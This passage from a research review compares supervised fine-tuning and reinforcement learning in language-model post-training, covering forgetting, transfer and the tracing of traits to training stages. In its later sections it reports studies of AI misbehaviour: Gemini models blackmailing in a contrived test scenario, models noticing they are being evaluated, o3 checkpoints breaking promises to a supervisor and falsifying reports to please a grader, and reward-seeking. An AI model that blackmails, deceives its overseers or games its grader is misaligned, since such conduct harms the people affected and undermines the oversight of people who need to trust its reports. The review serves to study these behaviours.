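|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Arithmetic game, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

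Training a model on long reasoning about a simple arithmetic game improved its performance in coding and science, although the examples included neither. The model seems to have learned general procedures such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Weaker models trained on the same reasoning improved little or got worse, though they tended to copy its length.

These findings also cast doubt on Huan and colleagues' worst results. Both groups used the same base model and teacher, yet Ren and colleagues' model scored 72.8 on the hallucination test after SFT, while Huan and colleagues' scored 2.3. SFT itself cannot explain such a large difference, although the two groups may have run the test differently.

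The newer studies disagree about the value of repetition. Ren and colleagues found that eight passes through 2,500 examples worked better than one pass through 20,000, for the same number of examples processed, whereas Hou and colleagues found that distinct answers helped more than repetition. One possible explanation is that long reasoning is hard to imitate, so a model needs to see it several times, but neither group tested this on the other's data.

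### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

A model can do well on new tasks and still lose abilities it had before. To compare this loss under reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They then tested the models on unrelated tasks that the models could do before this training. Because faster learning usually means more forgetting, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As the new skill improved, scores on the old tasks hardly changed with RL but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics.

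The amount of forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on prompts from the new task:

Σ p₀ ln(p₀/p)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability for an answer and p is the trained model's. The old tasks do not appear in this formula, so developers can calculate it during training without collecting any old data.

The Australia example shows why RL tends to keep this number small. Suppose the starting model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.24, the equally correct "It's Canberra" 0.01, and everything else 0.75. Three trained models are all right 99 percent of the time:

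| Model | "Canberra" | "It's Canberra" | Everything else | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Keeps the ratio of the two answers | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2.89 |
| Concentrates on the common answer | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.90 |
| Switches to the rare answer | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 3.95 |

Most of the divergence, 3.24 nats before the other terms reduce it, comes from no longer giving wrong answers, and no successful training can avoid that. The rest depends on which right answer the model learns to give. An RL run samples "Canberra" 24 times as often as "It's Canberra", so it mostly reinforces the answer the model already gave most often. SFT moves the model to whatever wording the examples use. If they all say "It's Canberra", the model has to change its usual wording, which doesn't make its answers more correct.

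Concentrating a model's output on an already common answer adds almost nothing to the divergence. RL can therefore narrow the range of solutions a model produces, as Yue and colleagues found, while leaving its other abilities largely intact.

### Controls and contrary results

To test the explanation more strictly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that they could train to completion many times. They first trained it to recognise pictures of clothing and to respond to a handwritten odd digit with any odd digit, and to an even one with any even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A single curve relating forgetting to KL divergence fitted both SFT and RL, and accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting. In the language models, a curve of the same kind accounted for 71 percent.

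They varied the source of the answers and the use of penalties for wrong ones:

- **SFT on ideal labels.** For the digits, the researchers could calculate the set of correct labels closest to the starting model. SFT on these labels forgot less than RL did.
- **SFT on an RL-trained model's answers.** This gave the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as RL itself.
- **RL without negative weights.** A version that reinforced right answers but did not push down wrong ones still stayed close to the starting model.

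The last control contradicts Lai and colleagues, who had attributed RL's advantage to its use of wrong answers. Together, the controls suggest that forgetting depends on the answers a model learns to give, and that RL causes less of it because the model writes those answers itself. On-policy distillation should share this advantage, since the student also writes its own text.

Later evidence for the rule is more mixed. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports that RL changes a model less and causes less forgetting than SFT, but a larger KL divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Across the paper's models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was only 0.52, so a linear fit accounts for about 27 percent of the variation.

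Models trained with RL can also forget old tasks when they learn one task after another. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the loss on an old task is limited by how much the model's behaviour has changed on that task's inputs. The usual KL penalty covers only inputs from the current task, so it protects old abilities only if the old and new inputs are similar. The divergence that Shenfeld and colleagues measured is a convenient substitute for the one in this proof, but it may be a poor one when tasks have little in common.

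Developers can also reduce forgetting during SFT. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested a KL penalty combined with extra text that stands in for the model's earlier training data. On models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, a weak penalty with this text reduced forgetting more than sevenfold, and the models learned the new task as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. But keeping a model close to its starting point does not teach it to follow new instructions. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty improved transfer to reworded tasks less than varied prompts did, and sometimes slightly reduced performance on the original task.

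### Which habits survive

SFT on another model's answers tends to replace a model's general style, even on requests unlike the training examples. Huan and colleagues asked their mathematics-trained models to write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets, then counted the tokens in each reply that the base model would have ranked lower. The RL-trained model's reply contained 14, including the brackets. The SFT model's contained 158, including many instances of "Wait" and "Alternatively", because it reasoned about the email as if it were a mathematics problem. On prompts that test instruction following, the KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on solutions without long reasoning.

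Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety habits. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long mathematical reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the answer was "for educational purposes". SFT on the same solutions without the reasoning did much less damage. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics lowered scores for both safety and helpfulness, and the scores fell further as the model moved away from its starting point. The losses were smaller in larger models.

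RL more often leaves a model's tone, format and general knowledge unchanged, unless the reward acts on them. It can also leave faults from earlier training in place. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to a model after too much SFT on the card game, the model kept using the old card values, and RL could not restore its ability to follow the new rule.

Later training that changes a model only slightly on average can still remove a particular habit. In Baines and colleagues' charter experiments, for example, the midtraining documents had much less effect when RL followed than when SFT did. How much of a habit survives also depends on whether the later examples or rewards support it.

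## Tracing an assistant's traits to a training stage

Any stage of training can introduce a trait, and later stages can strengthen, weaken or hide it. To find out which stage is responsible, researchers compare checkpoints saved during training, retrain the model without one stage, or change the data used in a stage.

### Comparing checkpoints and leaving out stages

The developers of Olmo 3 published checkpoints from every training stage, so outsiders can test when a trait appears. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, used five safety benchmarks to measure how often the model writes that it may be taking a test. The rate was about 1 percent during pretraining. SFT raised it substantially, DPO brought it back down, and RLVR raised it again. Comparing only the base and final models would have missed the fall. Bharadwaj and Kirk also cite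 a more controlled comparison between two released versions. The later version had the same data at every stage but about three more weeks of RLVR, and it mentioned being tested roughly twice as often.

DPO had a similar effect on other traits. Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct increased during SFT and decreased during DPO. They predicted the changes during DPO from the dataset alone by comparing the model's internal activity on the preferred and rejected answers. The rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.741.

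Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) describes similar work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which traced unwanted changes in a model's behaviour to individual pairs of answers. One change, in how the model handled harmful requests, was a problem researchers already knew to look for. Another was a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish.

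Comparing checkpoints shows when a trait becomes visible, but an earlier stage may have made it possible. For example, the German replies of Berglund and colleagues' LLaMA model would seem to come from RL alone in such a comparison, although they also depended on documents from earlier training.

The credit that each stage gets also depends on the order of training. In the Australia example, suppose that SFT multiplies the odds of "Canberra" by 3 and RL multiplies them by 7, which is close to the effects calculated earlier:

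| Training | Odds of "Canberra" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 1 to 3 | 0.25 |
| SFT only | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| RL only | 7 to 3 | 0.70 |
| Both | 7 to 1 | 0.875 |

SFT adds 25 percentage points if it comes before RL and 17.5 if it comes after, while RL adds 45 points if it comes first and 37.5 if it comes second. In log-odds, SFT adds ln 3 (1.10) and RL adds ln 7 (1.95) in either order. In real training, SFT also changes which answers the model writes during RL, so even log-odds may not give each stage a fixed share.

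Leaving out a stage shows whether the trait depends on that stage, given the rest of the training. If two stages can each produce the trait, removing either one may make little difference, although removing both would eliminate it. Changing the data within a stage gives more detail, because an experimenter can vary only the answers while keeping the prompts and the loss the same. The effect is always measured relative to the replacement data, which may have traits of its own.

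### Gemini without reinforcement learning

In June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported what happens when Gemini gets no training after SFT. The team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual SFT data, and compared them with the released models on four kinds of test:

- **Alignment dilemmas.** A grading model judged whether Gemini made the wrong decision in a single-prompt scenario, and whether it recognised the scenario as a test.
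- **Safety.** The researchers measured how often Gemini gave unsafe replies to harmful prompts, and how often it refused harmless prompts that looked harmful.
- **Reward hacking.** Gemini worked as a coding agent on an algorithm, with a timing script that it could not edit. A grading model looked for cheating.
- **Ordinary use.** Grading models looked for particular behaviours in Gemini's reasoning and replies to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of the free version of AI Studio, Google's site for developers.

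The SFT-only models scored much like the released ones throughout, which the researchers had not expected. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and they plan to intervene in SFT. They do not extend the claim to other model families and note that it may not hold for later versions of Gemini.

They also warn that many of the behaviours flagged in the user prompts were probably false positives, which can make two models look more alike than they are. Suppose one model misbehaves in 1 percent of replies and another in 2 percent, and the grader wrongly flags 5 percent of good replies. The measured rates would be 6.0 and 6.9 percent, so the second model would appear to misbehave only about a sixth more often than the first, instead of twice as often.

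This experiment left out the RL stage, so it shows that Gemini does not need its own RL run to have these traits. It does not separate the effects of pretraining and SFT, or show what RL would do to a model without SFT. Most of the tests used single prompts, so they could also have missed a trait that appears mainly in long agent tasks.

### Changing who wrote the answers

If a model acquires an unwanted trait through SFT, deleting the examples that show it should help. In practice this often works poorly, and Google DeepMind's next update tried to explain why. It examined three traits that Gemini has after SFT alone:

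- **Date confusion.** Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The test consisted of 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
- **Blackmail.** Gemini blackmails someone in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.
- **Negative emotion.** Gemini expresses distress when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A grading model scored the intensity from 0 to 10.

Filtering could fail for several reasons. Mild examples of the trait might get past the filter, or the model might infer a whole character from the remaining answers. The prompts might leave the behaviour unspecified, so the model relies on what it learned in pretraining. Or pretraining might have fixed the trait so firmly that no SFT data could change it.

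To narrow these down, the researchers held the prompts fixed and changed the model that wrote the answers. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and made four training sets. The first kept Olmo's original answers, which QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 had written. For the other three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one set of new answers to the same prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

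Date confusion and blackmail persisted with Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers but not with Olmo's. With the three newly written sets, students tended to score higher on these traits when their teachers did, though they showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

Negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual SFT prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made no significant difference. Pretraining also seems to matter for this trait, because Olmo's base model expressed less negative emotion than Gemini's when both were trained on the same data.

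These results rule out one explanation and make two others unlikely. Pretraining cannot have made date confusion or blackmail inevitable, because changing the answers in the later training data removed both. Subliminal learning, in which unrelated text transfers a trait between models with the same starting parameters, is unlikely because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. A single hidden quality of being like Gemini probably does not explain all three traits, since they behaved differently.

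### Why replacement worked better than deletion

The researchers next looked for the examples that mattered. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date, and in 540 at least one of them involved role-play. The first group turned out to be important for date confusion and the second for blackmail:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Trait after training |
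|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Still present |

Gemini's answers to 5 to 7 percent of the prompts were therefore enough to produce the trait. Replacing those answers with Olmo's removed the trait, but deleting them had almost no effect.

A model can still give a wrong answer after a developer deletes every instance of it from the example answers. Suppose careful writers always say that Australia's capital is "Canberra" and careless ones always say "Sydney", with odds of 1.25 to 1 in favour of a careful writer. Several of the example answers say "Sydney", and three on other subjects each contain a misspelling that is three times as common among careless writers. If the developer deletes every answer about Australia, the misspellings still lower the odds to 1.25/27, or about 0.046 to 1. A model that infers one writer from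 all the examples would then answer "Sydney" 96 percent of the time. If the developer instead kept one of the deleted answers and corrected it to "Canberra", that would rule out the careless writer.

The researchers could not tell whether their result comes from an inference of this kind or from a simpler spread from milder examples. When they mixed Gemini's and Olmo's answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which they consider mild evidence for the inference. They suggest that blackmail spreads through a general tendency to role-play, but other selections of answers also affected it. In one run, blackmail increased even though they used Gemini's answers for only 89 prompts from a safety dataset, which one of the models had refused, and Olmo's for the rest.

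Olmo is an imperfect comparison for blackmail because, after its own SFT, it almost never noticed the opportunity, so its low rate probably reflects limited ability. The Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers is more informative because it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other Gemini models, but was the least likely to blackmail when it did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers for this experiment after its full post-training, so the traits it passed on through SFT may have begun in its own RL. The researchers suggest that developers could instil a behaviour in a teacher through RL and then pass it on through SFT. Leaving RL out of the student's training cannot show whether a trait began in the teacher's RL. An experimenter would have to compare the same teacher's answers before and after its RL, and if that teacher had learned from an older model, the older model would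 need the same comparison.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues view a chat assistant as one of the characters that a pretrained model can write. They call this character the Assistant, and they call their view the persona selection model. It would explain why pretraining and example answers influence the assistant's traits so much, and they offer three kinds of evidence for it.

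The first kind comes from how training generalises, as in emergent misalignment, but it need not involve bad behaviour. A model fine-tuned on archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. A person who uses those names is more likely to be living in that period.

Assistants also describe themselves in ways that make more sense for a human character than for a program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained a craving for sugar by referring to "our ancestors". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blazer. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal for dangerous AI in thought experiments and stories. It is hard to see what in post-training would reward that.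 These examples show that pretraining text influences the Assistant, but they were chosen because they are striking, so they do not show how much of its ordinary behaviour comes from pretraining.

The third kind of evidence comes from inside the network. Sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features, usually still work on a post-trained model when they were built for its base model. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in the network's activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. In one study, fewer than 1 percent of the features were specific to the post-trained model, and such features often related to refusals or the chat format. Marks and colleagues point out that features reused from pretraining may be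 easier to interpret, so researchers could be overlooking new ones.

### Knowing something and using it in an answer

Post-training can change which of a model's representations affect its answers, even if it leaves most of them in place. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this by asking six open base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in the wrong order.

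Post-training made these answers worse on average. Laubrock measured sensitivity with d′, the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence for the two kinds of text. A judge who cannot tell them apart has a d′ of zero. After post-training, d′ fell by an average of 0.34, which would reduce the accuracy of an unbiased judge who started at zero from 50 to 43 percent. In the two models with checkpoints for each stage, the change occurred during SFT.

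To locate the change, Laubrock copied internal states from one checkpoint into another. From the middle layers onwards, the change transferred with the states at the positions after the text, where the model processes the question and prepares its answer, but not with the states for the text itself. In earlier layers, the representation of the text also contributed in one of the two models.

Post-training helped on another task, judging whether negated statements were true. True and false statements could be told apart almost perfectly from every model's internal activity, but several models used this information in their answers only after post-training. In a further experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model became better at identifying who wrote newspaper and textbook passages, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed.

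These findings fit the persona selection model's claim that post-training mostly reuses what pretraining built. They do not show that what is reused is a character, since judging who wrote a text is not a personality trait. The findings also show that changing how a model uses its representations can reverse its answers.

### Agency outside the persona

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains. At one extreme is the view that the language model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other is the view that the network has its own alien goals and uses the Assistant only as a mask. Many people picture this network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction.

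An intermediate view is that training creates a simple mechanism that selects between characters. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, but the assistant's answers taken together are deceptive.

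An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows that an assistant's preferences can influence text outside its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a task Claude prefers and a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88 percent of the time and with the opposite result 1 percent of the time. Its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability in such cases. The network might have acquired preferences of its own, or the Assistant's traits might have carried over to the other characters the network writes.

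Two main arguments support the view that the Assistant accounts for most goal-directed behaviour. First, if post-training mainly brings out existing abilities, it has little opportunity to build a new agent. Second, a pretrained network can already simulate people who pursue goals, so adjusting one of these simulations is probably easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch.

Both arguments weaken as the amount of RL training increases. Networks with random starting parameters have learned to play Go at a superhuman level through RL alone, so RL can produce goal-directed behaviour that did not come from a character in text. Marks and colleagues expect much larger RL runs to provide more opportunity for this. But they also say their model did not seem to become a worse guide to assistants' behaviour during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially.

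### Reward-seeking across RL checkpoints

If RL builds aims that differ from the Assistant's, one plausible aim is to get a high score. A model with this aim is a reward-seeker, which is not the same as a reward hacker. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a reward-seeker that does not hack. The model could cheat on a coding test but does the task properly because it expects a grader to catch the cheating. It behaves the same as a model that wants to do the task well, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two.

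Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model follows its grader's wishes or its users' by changing what the model believes each prefers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents claiming, for example, that OpenAI's automatic grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse. If each copy adopts whatever its grader supposedly likes, the model is sensitive to the grader's wishes rather than the users'. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model behaved, so that the copies could not simply imitate an example.

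The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, although the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four evaluations.

They then applied it to four checkpoints from a long RL run in the training of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve abilities and included no safety training. They made 36 fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader increased during RL. Results for pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any authority they had read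 about.

A further test put honesty in conflict with finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but needed the tool to do the job. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
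| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A second scenario, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. The late checkpoint's rate of 87 percent was close to its rate before the researchers changed its beliefs, so telling it that the grader rewards honesty had the largest effect. Its honest behaviour looks fragile because it depends on what the model believes about its grader.

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on the promise-breaking task, but small or uncertain on some pairings in two other coding evaluations. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might just absorb the documents better, or be more likely to remember them because they reason for longer. They concluded that neither explanation could account for the increase.

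On 4 December 2026, vigji reported trying to replicate the study on Olmo 3, using published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and not finding the effect. RLVR therefore does not produce measurable reward-seeking in every model. Olmo 3 differs from o3 in its base model, SFT data and RL tasks, and probably had much less RL, so the result does not show which of these differences matters. A less capable model may also have a weaker concept of a grader for the documents to change.

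Safety training may also reduce the tendency. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than the checkpoints from the RL run, and a comment on the post suggests that safety training came in between. The comment also quotes an OpenAI report that reasoning about reward increased again when the company gave safety-trained models more capabilities training, though OpenAI had not studied this in depth.

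Reward-seeking can come from the persona itself. A student who writes whatever the examiner wants is a familiar human character, and RL could make the Assistant more like that student. Højmark and colleagues' check supports this. They made their grader-pleasing model with SFT alone, by having a model play that part and training it on the results, and their method still detected the preference. A positive result therefore shows that a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader, but cannot show whether the aim belongs to the Assistant or to something else in the network.

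Some reasoning models write strange or seemingly meaningless phrases that no human writer would use, which is a different kind of evidence that RL can go beyond the characters in pretraining text. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves that SFT limits how far a model's language can drift in this way, whereas RLVR does not. In Koller's experiments, the drift arose when RLVR trained a model on kinds of reasoning that the base model could not produce. Koller also proves that limiting the drift limits the expected reward, which agrees with DeepSeek's finding that rewarding a consistent language slightly lowered R1's performance.

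Whether this counts against the persona selection model depends on how the network treats the written reasoning. If it treats the reasoning as the Assistant's thoughts, the reasoning should stay readable, as a person's would. Marks and colleagues think the network might instead treat it as intermediate work that helps produce the Assistant's reply. Strange reasoning could then still lead to an answer in the Assistant's usual character.
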